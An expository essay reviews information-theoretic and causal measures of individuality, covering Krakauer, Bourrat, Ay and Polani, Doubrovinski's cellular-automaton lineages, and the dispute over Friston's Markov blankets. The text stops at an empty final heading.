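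Rajpal and colleagues also computed nC, which measures environmental determination, but they used it to track the effect of the mutation rate and not to place a boundary. Its values were much lower than those of organismal individuality. Single species had their highest nC at the mutation rates where they also outscored groups on organismal individuality. At these rates, groups of six lost their organismal individuality but kept some environmental determination. A group's past can therefore stop predicting its future while its surroundings still help to predict it, which is one reason to compute both scores. These results all come from simulation, and Rajpal and colleagues say that real data will require further work, including a normalisation that allows comparison between data sets.

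### How many boundaries there are to try

Of the 2ⁿ subsets of n variables, Bourrat counts 2ⁿ − 2 as candidate systems, because neither the system nor the environment may be empty. Ten variables therefore give 1,022 candidates. Each two-way split appears twice, with system and environment swapped, and the analyst has to score both versions. If the aim is to divide all the variables among several individuals at once, there are 115,975 ways to partition ten variables and more than 51 trillion for twenty. The 1,024 possible species of the Tangled Nature model could form about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ groups of six, although only a few species exist at any time.

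Adding the best variable at each step would need only 55 evaluations for ten variables, but it would miss synergy. Suppose that S' = S xor D xor R, where D and R are both random. Adding both D and R raises A* to 1 and lowers nC to 0. Adding either one alone leaves A* at 0 and nC at 1, so the search would stop before it tried them together.

Bourrat suggests a different shortcut for simple multicellular organisms: assuming that neighbouring cells interact most and ignoring groups of distant cells. He notes that nerve, hormonal and immune cells break this assumption, and so would an ant colony spread over several patches of ground. In their 2014 preprint, Krakauer and colleagues expected boundaries to show up as differences in the rate of change, because organisms typically change faster than their surroundings. That would help with an animal in a stable forest, but not with the lizard, because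 it and its disturbances change equally fast.

### The time step and the choice of variables

The boundary can also depend on how often the observer records the system. When the observer records every step, the double test joins the lizard to its random disturbances. With a recording only every second step, the lizard's next recorded rock depends on its present rock and two disturbances, one of which has not yet occurred, so the present states do not help predict the next recorded ones. A* is then 0 both for the lizard alone and for the lizard with its disturbances, nC is also 0, and there is no reason to join them. Bourrat thinks it implausible that one grouping would remain adequate over widely different time steps, and expects longer steps to call for groupings that leave out more detail.

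The choice of variables matters for a similar reason. Bourrat imagines twelve swimming cells and asks whether they are better described as four organisms of three cells each. He replaces each group of three with its average direction and compares predictions made from the averages with predictions made by following every cell. In one population, the cells of a group head in directions of 240, 220 and 200 degrees, all within 20 degrees of their average of 220. In another, the directions are 350, 240 and 80 degrees. The average is about 223, but one cell differs from it by 143 degrees, so treating the three as a single organism would give poor predictions.

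Good agreement on direction might still have an outside cause. If food diffuses from the corners of the dish, neighbouring cells swim the same way because they follow the same gradient. An observer who recorded only direction would see multicellular organisms, but might not if they also recorded how the cells respond to light. Bourrat therefore wants the same grouping to work for many traits. He also suggests measuring the prediction error with the state of the environment held fixed, which helps only if the observer has recorded the food.

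## Interventions, exact copies and identity over time

Observation alone cannot distinguish a one-bit system that keeps its own state (S' = S) from one that copies an unchanging environment with the same value (S' = E). The two records are identical, so every score computed from them is too, wherever the boundary is drawn. Both systems have A* = 1. An intervention that flips S distinguishes them, because only the first system keeps the new value.

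### Bourrat's causal measure

Bourrat interprets Krakauer and colleagues' claim that an individual propagates information into its future as a causal one, meaning that the system's earlier state must help bring about its later state. A* measures only association, so a weathervane in a steady wind scores high. Bourrat finds it surprising that the 2020 theory left out causation, because three of its five authors had already proposed a causal measure in *Autonomy*.

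His replacement is

Â = I(S'; Ŝ).

The hat means that an experimenter sets S, and the analyst has to choose how often to set each value. Bourrat allows equal frequencies, the frequencies found in the population, or a "normal" range, depending on what the measure is for. Setting S at random breaks any link between S and other differences among the systems, just as random assignment in a clinical trial breaks any link between the treatment and other differences among the patients. With each value set half the time, Â is 1 bit for the system that keeps its state and 0 for the one that copies its environment.

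Nobody can carry out a perfect intervention, which would change S and nothing else that affects S'. Analysts who know the causal graph can sometimes calculate its result from observations instead. In the model of Krakauer and colleagues, the formula is

P(s'|do(s)) = Σₑ P(e) P(s'|s,e).

Because this formula adjusts for E, Bourrat concludes that in their model Â is equivalent to colonial individuality, A = I(S';S|E), and that A is therefore the best of the three original scores. But Â and A can differ even for one-bit systems. When S and E always match, no record has S = 0 and E = 1, yet the formula requires the probability of S' for that combination. If the system also keeps its own state, A is 0 and Â is 1.

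A and Â also differ under the XOR rule, where the lizard changes rocks whenever a random disturbance occurs. The formula for Â averages over the disturbances before measuring information, so putting the lizard on a particular rock gives no information about its next one, and Â is 0. A measures the information separately for each state of the environment and then averages, so A is 1. Bourrat's measure therefore does not count behaviour that depends jointly on the system and its surroundings, which is much of what Krakauer and colleagues meant by colonial individuality.

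Bourrat says that Â and A differ in general, and he describes a case where the system affects part of its environment within a single time step. In a simple version, an ant marks its present place with scent and returns to the scent at the next step. Given the scent, the ant's present place adds no information about its next place, so A is 0. But if an experimenter moves the ant before it leaves its mark, its next place changes, so Â is 1. Bourrat would adjust for the parts of the environment that influence the ant, but not for the parts through which the ant influences its own future.

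### An illustration from evolution

Bourrat applies his measure to evolutionary transitions in which units such as single cells come to form larger individuals. He uses the 2020 ecological scaffolding model by Black and colleagues, in which outside conditions at first hold cells together in groups, and the groups later hold together without that support. S₁ is the cell, and S₂ is a group that includes the cell and part of its former environment E₁. An early sign of a transition would be a rise in I(E₁'; Ŝ₁), the cell's causal influence on its surroundings, a quantity that Krakauer and colleagues do not consider.

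The group becomes a candidate individual when

Â(S₂) / H(Ŝ₂) ≥ Â(S₁) / H(Ŝ₁),

where the right-hand side is the cell's value before the transition. Dividing by the entropy prevents the group from winning only because it has more possible states. The division also lets a system with very few states reach the maximum, so Bourrat suggests using this ratio only above a minimum entropy, which the observer must choose.

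He adds a second condition, that Â(S₂) should vary little when an experimenter sets the group's environment to different states. If the group persists in only one environment, it still depends on the scaffold. Meeting this condition means little without meeting the first, because a weathervane that follows a random wind has an Â of 0 whichever way the wind blows, and so the variance of its Â is 0.

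Bourrat concedes that Â cannot distinguish an organism from half an organism or from one of its tissues. He suggests counting only the coarsest description at which Â is highest and leaves the details to future work.

### Information flow

Nihat Ay, another of the 2020 theory's five authors, had earlier helped develop a causal measure of this kind. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006), a preprint of an article that appeared in 2008, compares measuring information flow to following water in a river. Hydrologists add a dye that the river does not normally contain and see where it turns up. Injecting random noise into a system and looking for it elsewhere would be the equivalent, but it would not reveal how much information flows when nobody interferes, because information flows, unlike water flows, are not additive. Ay and Polani therefore calculate the flow from the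 causal graph and the mechanism of each variable.

The information flow from X to Y, with Z held fixed by intervention, is

I(X → Y | Ẑ) = Σ p(z) p(x|ẑ) p(y|x̂,ẑ) log₂ [ p(y|x̂,ẑ) / Σₓ' p(x'|ẑ) p(y|x̂',ẑ) ],

where the outer sum runs over all values of x, y and z. The fraction compares the probability of y after someone sets X to x with its average over the values that X could take. If setting X makes no difference, the fraction is 1 and the flow is 0. Unlike mutual information, the flow has a direction. It is positive only if some chain of causes leads from X to Y without passing through Z.

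One of Ay and Polani's examples has the same structure as the opening pair. Two variables copy the same coin, and a third copies one of them. The conditional mutual information between the third variable and the one it copies, given the other, is 0, while the information flow is 1 bit. They then change the mechanism so that the third variable is random whenever the two copies differ. The copies never differ without interference, so the record stays the same, but the flow falls to 0.31 bits because information flow depends on what a system would do in states it never enters on its own.

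In another example, two bits always have opposite values and both switch at every step. Each bit might be inverting its own state, or the two might be exchanging states. Transfer entropy, a widely used measure of how much one process's past helps to predict another, is 0 either way. If the analyst fixes one bit's present state, the information flow from the other bit into the fixed bit's next state is 1 bit when they exchange states and 0 when they don't. The mechanism matters for counting individuals, because bits that invert themselves are two self-contained systems, whereas only the pair keeps its own information when the bits exchange states. The scores A*, A and nC don't distinguish these cases, since they are 1, 0 and 0 for each bit under both mechanisms.

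The table compares the observational scores with Â and with the flow from S to S' when E is held fixed, all in bits. The ant marks its place within the time step.

| Case | A* | A | Â | Flow, E held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S keeps its bit, and E happens to match | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S copies a matching, unchanging E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The ant follows its own scent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| S' = S xor a random E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

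The systems in the first three rows can produce the same record, so no score computed from the record could distinguish them. The causal measures differ from one another on both the ant and the XOR rule. Holding the scent fixed blocks the route by which the ant affects its own future. For XOR, holding E fixed reveals an influence that Â averages away.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the strength of a cause. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) lists properties that such a measure should have and shows that information flow and transfer entropy lack some of them on graphs of at most three variables. It instead treats each arrow in the graph as a channel, corrupts the channel by intervention, and measures how far the overall probability distribution moves. In the XOR case, sending random values along the arrow from S to S' moves the distribution by 1 bit, which agrees with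 the last column. Ay returned to the problem in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2021). He argues that conditional mutual information often misrepresents causes because it conditions on distinctions that do not belong to the channel, and he proposes a version tied to the channel.

### Two exact copies

All these measures score one candidate at a time, using probabilities over many runs. Reproduction creates a different problem, because a parent and its offspring, or two offspring, may be identical. Doubrovinski's November 2026 preprint on cellular automata starts from this problem. It analyzes single runs using Kolmogorov complexity, K(x|y), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs x when given y. If x and y are exact copies, the program only has to repeat its input, so K(x|y) is a small constant however large the objects are. We therefore can't tell from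 their contents alone that there are two individuals. The same is true of two language-model contexts with identical text.

Doubrovinski proves that recording how the copies behave doesn't help if nobody intervenes. He gives each cell in a row two bits, places the same pattern in the first bits of two separate blocks of cells, and sets every second bit to 0. Under one rule nothing ever changes, while under the other the first bits stay where they are and the second bits move one cell to the right at each step. Both runs look frozen because shifting a row of zeros doesn't change it. But if an experimenter replaces the contents of the left block, the new second bits travel right under the second rule and eventually reach the other block.

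Knowing which interventions have an effect is also not enough. In another pair of rules, each cell has several bits, and patterns move one cell to the right at each step. One rule moves a cell's whole content, while the other moves only one bit, which records whether the cell had an odd or even number of 1s. The two rules produce identical runs from a starting pattern that uses only the first bit of each cell. Interventions make a difference in exactly the same places under both rules, but with eight-bit cells the second rule destroys seven-eighths of the information an experimenter puts in.

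### Transmission and separation

Doubrovinski combines the two ingredients by measuring how much information about a perturbation arrives elsewhere. He replaces the contents of a region σ at one time with an arbitrary pattern δ and runs the automaton. The resulting contents of a region τ, at the same or a later time, are v. What is already known is z, including the rule, the two times, the location of σ and everything outside σ.

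The region σ transmits to τ at level k, written σ ⇒ₖ τ, if

K(location of τ | z) ≤ k, and K(δ | z, v) ≤ k for at least three-quarters of all patterns δ.

In words, a short program can find τ, and someone who sees τ needs at most k more bits to work out what the experimenter did to σ. The regions are separated at level k, written σ ⊥ₖ τ, if

I(δ : v | z) ≤ k for at least three-quarters of all patterns δ.

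Here I is an algorithmic version of mutual information, K(δ|z) + K(v|z) − K(δ,v|z). Separation means that τ contains almost no information about the change. A region that can hold more than about 2k bits can't satisfy both conditions, but it may satisfy neither, for example if only half of the perturbation reaches it.

Doubrovinski shows that, apart from fixed constants, the separation condition and the second part of transmission are versions of Ay and Polani's information flow, with every perturbation equally likely and the surroundings held fixed. The new parts are the penalty for locating τ and the way he links regions over time.

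### Lineages, splitting and merging

A lineage is a sequence of regions, one for each time step, in which consecutive regions determine each other's contents to within k bits and every region transmits to all later ones. The contents can therefore change completely over a long period, as the molecules of a body do, provided they change gradually and the lineage carries perturbations forward.

The first condition is weak for simple objects. If a short program describes the whole run, it also describes every region of it, including empty ones, so a drifting patch of empty space satisfies the condition. The condition restricts the sequence much more when the pattern has no short description. If the pattern holds 100 bits and k is 5, a sequence that starts from it needs roughly 20 steps or more to reach empty space. Averaging over many random patterns would hide this dependence on the particular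 object.

At any given time, two lineages belong to the same individual if they occupy the same region or if one transmits to the other, then or later. So do two lineages connected by a chain of such links. An individual undergoes fission when it divides into two groups of lineages, and two individuals undergo fusion when they become one. Individuals therefore form a family tree, or a network if separated lineages rejoin.

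Doubrovinski applies this to the ship of Theseus. Workers replace a ship's planks one at a time, store the old planks and later build a second ship from them. Before the work starts, a change to the ship shows up in both later ships, through the hull or the planks, so there is one individual. Afterwards, a change to the stored planks affects only the reassembled ship and a change to the hull only the repaired one, so the original ship has divided. On this account, there is no further fact about which later ship is the original, and comparing their contents would not supply one.

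The definition seems to handle fusion less well. Suppose two lineages meet at step 50, and from then on the second records everything that happened to the first. A change made to the first at step 10 stays there until they meet and then passes to the second. The first lineage therefore transmits to the second at step 10, and the two count as one individual 40 steps before they meet, unless the combined cost exceeds k. If the second lineage takes in only part of the first, transmission may fail, and they remain two. The number of individuals at a given time also depends on how long the analyst watches. Doubrovinski proves no theorem about fusion, and his list of open problems includes constructing an automaton in which lineages provably separate and rejoin.

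### The parity rule

His main theorem concerns a well-known automaton on a square grid. Each cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four neighbours (above, below, left and right) are 1, and 0 otherwise. If only one cell starts as 1, its four neighbours are 1 after one step. After two steps, only the four cells two places away from it in those same directions are 1, because every other cell had an even number of neighbours at 1.

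Let the parent be any pattern in a square of side q, with zeros everywhere else. At step s, an observer can reconstruct the parent from any one of the four squares of the same size that lie s cells to the right of, to the left of, above and below the original. In the right-hand square, for example, the rightmost column equals the parent's rightmost column, the next column depends only on the parent's two rightmost columns, and so on, so the observer can solve for the parent one column at a time.

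Changes spread by at most one cell per step, and the four squares move apart too quickly for a change in one to reach another. Doubrovinski proves that from step q onwards no change to one square can affect the others, and concludes that one individual has become four by step q. At steps that are powers of two and at least q, each square is also an exact copy of the parent. For example, a 4×4 pattern has four exact copies at step 4.

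The result holds for every threshold k from a fixed constant up to almost q², the number of bits in the parent's square. Doubrovinski proposes treating the length of this range as a degree of individuality, since a division that appears at only a few thresholds would be marginal. He does not calculate the constants, so the range could be empty for small squares.

The count of four applies to these four lineages, which he chose in advance. To find descendants without naming them first, he searches for connected regions of nearly minimal size to which the parent transmits. The regions must be connected because half of the right-hand square and half of the left-hand square together determine the parent exactly, even though they belong to separate copies. At sufficiently large powers of two, each descendant region overlaps exactly one of the four squares. The result is less clear between powers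 of two. For a 4×4 parent, he found by computation sixteen squares that determine the parent at steps 12 and 20, and he only conjectures that a count over all descendant lineages would also give four individuals.

The theorem also holds for any parent, including a blank one. A square of zeros in an empty grid would become four individuals, because the definitions depend on where a perturbation would go, not on whether anything is there. This makes it doubtful that the theorem detects individuals in the ordinary sense.

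Doubrovinski's companion preprint, *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026), addresses part of the difficulty by asking whether an object reproduces itself or the rule merely copies it. His test divides the object into a code and a machine. Offspring inherit changes to the code but not changes to the machine, which they rebuild from the code. An object passes only if removing its machine also stops the code from being copied. The parity rule fails because it copies every pattern. Doubrovinski wants the definition to include the self-reproducing machine that John von Neumann designed and Arthur Burks published in 1966, but his proof that it does rests on hypotheses he has not established.

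### Why the parity rule has no preferred scale

So far the analyst has chosen which square counts as the parent. Doubrovinski removes this choice by considering all regions at once, which gives a nested structure of parts within wholes. He identifies preferred sizes using a condition he calls autonomy. A region is autonomous if perturbations inside it reach a later region in full while perturbations of a surrounding collar of cells leave almost no trace there. He describes this as an interventional analogue of a Markov blanket. A size is preferred if regions of that size remain autonomous for long periods and over wide ranges of the thresholds.

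Under the parity rule, the effect of a perturbation adds to whatever else happens. How far a collar's influence reaches therefore depends on the region's shape and the time elapsed, not on its contents. The parent's square scores the same as any other square of its size, so no square stands out as an individual. For a 4×4 square with a collar one cell wide, Doubrovinski calculated that the collar contributes nothing to the right-hand square at steps 8, 16, 24 and 32, but up to 12 bits at other times.

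An automaton with preferred individuals would need boundaries, and he explains why two simple designs fail. If the membrane consists of cells in a particular state, most random perturbations of the region will break it. If the rule makes certain cells permanently inert, it already separates the enclosed regions, and measuring information adds nothing. He thinks a useful example would need a membrane that repairs itself, but he has not yet built one.

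### Limits and comparison

The definitions apply to deterministic systems, in which an experimenter can restart a run from exactly the same state with one region changed. The simulated ecosystems in which Rajpal and colleagues tested the original scores are random, and real organisms can't be rerun. Doubrovinski also takes as given which cells can be set independently. His results still hold if the cells are relabelled, but not if they are recoded so that several merge into one.

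Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Counting how many perturbations lead to the same response can replace it in the separation condition and part of the transmission condition, but not in the penalty for locating a region or the comparison of successive contents. Counting also takes a lot of computation without a shortcut like the parity rule's simple arithmetic, because a 4×4 square has 65,536 possible patterns and a 10×10 square has about 10³⁰.

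The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the companion paper still contains placeholders for missing references. According to the preprint's declaration, the AI system Claude Opus 5.5 formulated the definitions, stated and proved the results, ran the computations and wrote the text. Doubrovinski supplied several of the main ideas and directed the revisions. A reader can check the copying at powers of two by hand, but the more general results need independent checking before anyone relies on them.

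Doubrovinski compares his approach with four others, two of which I have not yet mentioned. Integrated information theory is a theory of consciousness that assigns borders to systems. Autopoiesis is the study of systems that produce themselves, and the comparison covers its application to patterns in the Game of Life. He calls his entries for the other approaches provisional and uses a question mark where he could not decide from his reading.

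| Condition | Doubrovinski | Krakauer and colleagues | Ay and Polani | Integrated information | Autopoiesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells exact copies apart | yes | ? | yes | yes | ? |
| Follows an object as its contents change | yes | no | not applicable | no | yes |
| Represents fission and fusion | yes | no | not applicable | no | ? |
| Gives the same verdict after recoding | yes | partly | partly | partly | ? |
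| Uses both information and interventions | yes | no | yes | yes | ? |
| Applies to a single run | yes | no | partly | partly | yes |
| Needs no regions chosen in advance | yes | partly | no | yes | yes |

His approach meets all seven conditions because he designed it to. The "yes" for recoding comes with exceptions, and the "yes" for fission and fusion is generous, since his only theorem of this kind concerns fission. Bourrat's measure, which is not in the table, would change the entry for Krakauer and colleagues on interventions. It would not by itself let them follow an object whose parts are replaced, because Â still compares a fixed set of variables with itself one step later.

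## Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Doubrovinski looks for boundaries by disturbing a system, but most researchers who look for Markov blankets don't intervene. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off inside from outside. Pearl devised it to help with reasoning under uncertainty, and its later use in biology has led to a long dispute about whether a blanket is part of a model or part of the world.

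### The blanket in a Bayesian network

Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 for Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram with one node for each variable and arrows that never form a loop. An arrow runs from a parent to a child when the child's probabilities depend directly on the parent. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a version of Pearl's burglar alarm.

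Motion in a house (m) can come from a burglar (b) or a neighbour's cat (c). The alarm (a) responds to motion, but a power surge (e) can also set it off. Two neighbours have promised to phone if they hear it: Gloria (g), and John (j), who has tinnitus (t) and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent. The probability of any combination of the eight variables is

p(b) p(c) p(m|b,c) p(e) p(a|m,e) p(g|a) p(t) p(j|a,t).

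A node's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and the other parents of its children. The blanket of motion is therefore {b, c, a, e}, and the blanket of John's call is {a, t}. Once we know whether the alarm went off and how bad John's tinnitus is, learning about the cat won't improve our estimate of the chance that he will phone.

The blanket includes the other parents of a node's children because a child with two parents is a collider, and conditioning on a collider can make its parents dependent. Suppose something moves in the house on 20% of nights, a surge occurs independently on 5%, and the alarm sounds exactly when at least one of these happens. When it sounds, the probability of motion is 0.2/0.24, or 83%. If we then learn that there was a surge, the probability falls back to 20%, and if we learn that there was none, it rises to 100%. The blanket of the motion variable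 must therefore include the surge, even though the surge doesn't affect the motion.

Pearl originally called any set of variables that does this screening a Markov blanket, and the smallest such set a Markov boundary. Many authors now use "blanket" for the smallest set. Blankets are mainly used to save computation, because a program that estimates one variable at a time has to consult only that variable's blanket.

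Groups of variables have blankets too. For example, the blanket of the burglar and John's tinnitus together consists of motion, the cat, the alarm and John's call. The alarm network has 254 groups that leave out at least one variable, and each has a blanket, although for some groups it includes all the other variables. Having a blanket is therefore not enough to make a group a distinct thing.

### From a network to a boundary

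The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave blankets a new role in "Life as we know it" (2013), a paper about the origin of life. He simulated particles interacting through short-range forces in a viscous fluid, and prevented a third of them from exerting electrochemical forces on the rest. When the particles had clumped together, he recorded which ones affected which. He took the eight most densely coupled particles as the internal states and traced their parents, their children and the other parents of their children.

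Friston then divided this blanket into sensory states, which external states affect, and active states, which they do not. In a plot of the clump, the sensory and active particles surround the internal ones much as a membrane surrounds a cell.

Bruineberg and colleagues don't find the ring surprising, since the forces were short-range and the particles densely packed. They also question several of Friston's choices. He counted electrochemical influences but ignored the Newtonian forces in the simulation. His choice of eight internal particles seems largely arbitrary, and a different threshold for counting two particles as coupled would have changed the network. He also assumed that the clump had reached a steady state when he stopped the run.

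Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, extended the idea to everything that exists. He assumes that anything that exists has internal states that are statistically separable from external ones, and therefore has a blanket. The blanket consists of active states, which external states do not influence, and sensory states, which internal states do not influence. He builds each thing from the blankets of smaller things. At the scale of the solar system, a planet is only its surface. At smaller scales, the surface contains cities, the cities contain commuters with brains, and the brains contain cells. He describes this as blankets "all the way down", so he does not have to say what the smallest things are.

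In this scheme the influences form a loop, from internal to active to external to sensory states and back to internal. Pearl defined blankets for networks without loops, so Friston has to apply the definition to the joint probability distribution of all the states at a single moment, once the system has reached a steady state.

### What the free energy principle claims

Variational free energy is a quantity from statistics that scores a belief about something hidden in the light of an observation. Let x be the hidden state, y the observation and q(x) the probability that the belief assigns to x. Then

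F = Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x) / p(x,y)].

Suppose half of all watermelons are ripe, and a knock produces a resonant sound from 80% of ripe ones and 20% of unripe ones. You knock on one and hear a resonant sound. If you still think it is equally likely to be ripe or unripe, F is 1.32 bits. If you update to the correct 80% probability that it is ripe, F falls to its minimum of 1 bit. This minimum is −log₂ p(y), which measures how surprising the sound was, and any excess measures the error in the belief.

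The free energy principle is Friston's claim that if a system has a Markov blanket and is at steady state, its internal states can be described as minimising variational free energy. Inside and outside are independent once the state of the blanket is known, so all the information they share passes through the blanket. Each blanket state therefore has a typical internal state and a probability distribution over external states. An observer can pair the two and treat the internal state as a belief about what is outside. Active states change the outside, so the observer can also describe actions as bringing the world into line with the belief, which Friston calls active inference. The derivation requires conditions on the dynamics that other researchers have disputed.

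The weathervane from earlier sections shows that the pairing can require very little. Suppose the wind is equally likely to blow from the north or the south, the gust hitting the vane comes from the same direction as the wind 90% of the time, and the vane turns with the gust. The gust is a blanket between the vane and the wind. When the vane points north, the probability of a north wind is 90%, so its position encodes a well-calibrated belief about the wind. But the vane's colonial individuality (A) is zero, because once the environment is known, the vane's current position gives no further information about its next one.

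### Inference with a model and within a model

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that researchers have confused two uses of the Markov blanket. A Pearl blanket is a feature of a statistical model, used to draw inferences, while a Friston blanket is supposed to be a boundary in the world between an agent and its environment. They compare Pearl blankets to the contour lines on a map and Friston blankets to the mountains and rivers.

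Their evidence is mostly textual. In a 2018 paper, Micah Allen and Friston write that a boundary can be described as a Markov blanket, which is a statement about a model. On the next page they write that a system's existence depends on "conserving its boundary, known technically as a Markov blanket". Other authors write that blankets induce or create conditional independence, although in Pearl's usage a blanket is a set of variables for which the independence holds.

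The distinction between Pearl and Friston blankets separates two research programmes. In one, "inference with a model", a scientist or an organism uses a model to infer something hidden. One group, for instance, recorded people's brain activity and eye movements to infer which model of the scene their brains were most likely using. A Pearl blanket can simplify the calculations in such a study, but it doesn't identify the boundary between the person and their environment.

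In "inference within a model", the scientist represents the organism and its surroundings as one network and takes a blanket in that network to be the organism's boundary. Only this programme bears on where an agent ends. The scientist needs a reason to think that the network's structure matches the world's, and Bruineberg and colleagues say that the mathematics doesn't provide one.

Bruineberg and colleagues consider three ways to fill the gap between Pearl blankets and Friston blankets. A literalist holds that the world is itself a Bayesian network. That would fill the gap, but it would be a starting assumption about reality, not a finding. A realist holds that a blanket represents a real boundary, and then needs a principled reason to prefer one network over others. Bruineberg and colleagues doubt that the blanket adds much once there is such a reason. An instrumentalist regards the blanket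 as a useful modelling device, a view they consider less problematic but less interesting.

Facchin (2022) argues in *There is no “inference within a model”* that the instrumentalist version is circular, though he thinks a reliable rule for getting from blankets to real boundaries would teach us a lot. A blanket consists of the parents, children and co-parents of some target, so the analyst must pick out the target before looking for its blanket. This criticism applies to the simulation in which Friston picked out the eight internal particles before finding their blanket.

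### The knee-jerk example

Bruineberg and colleagues use a network for the knee-jerk reflex to show that a blanket depends on the model. In this network, a doctor's intention leads to a hammer tap, which activates neurons in the patient's spine. The patient's own intention can activate the same neurons through a motor command from the brain. Either these neurons or a kick from somebody else can move the leg.

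If the motor command is the internal state, its blanket contains the hammer, because the hammer is another parent of the spinal neurons. The doctor's intention, which is external, affects the hammer, so under Friston's rule the hammer is a sensory state and part of the patient's interface with the world. If the spinal neurons are the internal state instead, the blanket contains both the hammer and the other person's kick.

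A defender might reply that the network is too crude, because the hammer stretches a tendon, and a nerve signal from the stretched muscle activates the neurons. The last row of the table adds this signal.

| Network | Internal state | Blanket |
|---|---|---|
| As drawn | Motor command | Patient's intention, spinal neurons, hammer |
| As drawn | Spinal neurons | Motor command, hammer, leg movement, other person's kick |
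| Stretch signal added | Motor command | Patient's intention, spinal neurons, stretch signal |

The hammer is now outside the boundary, which matches common sense, but only because we added a variable. Adding more variables would move the boundary again. Bruineberg and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Anderson's point that there is always a cause closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse. The knee is the same in every version of the network, so only the choice of variables moves the boundary. The scores A*, A and nC had the same problem with Bourrat's swimming cells.

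Friston accepts that blankets are not unique. In a 2021 paper, he and his co-authors wrote that there are "a vast number of particular partitions for any given coupled dynamical system", and that starting from different internal states would give a different partition.

### The Markov blanket trick

Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Markov blanket trick*, object to the free energy principle's claim to generality. Once an analyst draws a blanket around part of a system, the formalism can describe the inside as inferring the outside. If the analyst can draw the blanket after the dynamics are known, then almost any dynamics can be redescribed as inference, and the redescription is no evidence that the system infers anything.

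The examples support them. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg showed in 2020 that a Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that regulates the speed of a steam engine, can be analysed as minimising free energy. Others have applied blankets to the Earth's climate and to chemical reactions controlled by enzymes. The weathervane also fits the framework, at least in that its internal states can be paired with beliefs.

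The philosopher Jakob Hohwy has suggested counting only the system that minimises the most free energy. Bruineberg and colleagues reply to such proposals that an analyst must separate sensory from active states before identifying systems that minimise free energy, and so already needs the blanket.

One can also accept that the principle applies to everything. Mel Andrews, another commentator, treats it as a modelling framework that makes testable predictions only when researchers add assumptions about a particular system. On this view, its breadth is no more a defect than the breadth of calculus. But then a blanket can't distinguish an agent from a governor, so the distinction must come from the added assumptions.

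### Realism without literalism

Several of the 35 commentaries published with the article defend the idea that blankets represent real boundaries. Kiverstein and Kirchhoff accuse Bruineberg and colleagues of a "literalist fallacy". They argue that a model can describe a real boundary approximately even if no organism literally has a Markov blanket, just as other idealised models describe real systems. They agree that scientists must decide where to put the blanket, but they deny that the decision is arbitrary, because it depends on what the scientist wants to explain. Here, that is how living things produce and maintain their own boundaries.

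Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, also defend realism, and they use the map analogy to support it. Hikers who see contour lines expect to find a slope, so the lines represent the terrain, although nobody expects to find lines on the ground. In the same way, a theory can represent the world through its structure. They think the existence of many blankets shows only that there are many real patterns of dependence, some more interesting than others.

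Their point about contour lines is good and weakens the analogy. But they also concede that the principle isn't interesting as a way to tell organisms from their environments, "which we can do well enough without it". They say it is valuable because it describes how systems maintain their boundaries, however we first identify them. They are therefore defending blankets as descriptions of known individuals and giving up on using them to discover unknown ones.

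In their response, Bruineberg and colleagues accept that moderate realism is possible, but maintain that some authors did write as literalists. They argue that moderate realists still need a stable, non-arbitrary way to match the model to the world, and that researchers have so far applied the formalism only to toy models that take this match for granted.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, prefer a continuum between instrumental and ontological interpretations to a sharp division. Bruineberg and colleagues sympathise but object to placing Pearl blankets at one end and Friston blankets at the other, because a realist can use a Pearl blanket to learn about the world and an instrumentalist can treat a Friston blanket as a convenient fiction. The abstract of Bruineberg and colleagues' 2020 preprint contrasts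 "instrumental Pearl blankets and realist Friston blankets", but the published article puts less weight on attitudes to science and more on the blanket's role.

### Whether there are two kinds of blanket

Other commentators consider the distinction unnecessary. Friston writes that both kinds "are just Markov blankets", and Ramstead calls them one mathematical object in different modelling contexts. They argue that a blanket is a statement about conditional independence, whether the probabilities describe a burglar alarm or a living cell.

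Bruineberg and colleagues reply by citing Friston's own statements. In a process where each state depends only on the one before, the future is independent of the past given the present state, and Friston's commentary offers the present state as an example of a Markov blanket. But in a 2021 paper, he and two co-authors had written that the present state is not a blanket in the sense they need, which concerns steady-state probabilities. They added that the free energy principle applies only when certain groups of variables do not directly influence one another. A Friston blanket therefore requires both conditional independence and further restrictions on the dynamics. Bruineberg and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument, because a restriction that excludes some Markov blankets can't be part of the definition of all of them.

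Friston is less clear about whether the boundary is real. He says that his use of blankets is ontological and that they carve nature at its joints, but he adds that "there are many ways of carving nature at its joints". This is compatible with Kiefer and Hohwy's realism about many patterns, but it doesn't help identify which pattern is the organism.

### Bayesian mechanics

The later defence is called Bayesian mechanics, a name Friston had used in 2019 for his account of things that act. In 2023, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel, Friston and colleagues presented it as a field in its own right in *On Bayesian mechanics*, which describes tools for modelling systems that look as if they are estimating the causes of their sensory states.

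The "as if" wording addresses much of the original criticism because it makes inference part of the description. It also drops a claim that some of the same people made in 2019, when Ramstead, Friston and two co-authors called their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems ontological and wrote that they were letting biological systems "carve out their own boundaries". The 2023 paper starts from systems already partitioned into internal, external and blanket states, so somebody still has to supply the partition.

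The debate over interpretation has continued. In 2024 Majid Beni argued for structural realism about the free energy principle. Doubrovinski's 2026 preprint treats boundaries as claims about causes, so it avoids the step from correlations to a physical boundary. Like the knee's boundary, though, his still depend on a prior choice of variables.

### The boundary of the mind

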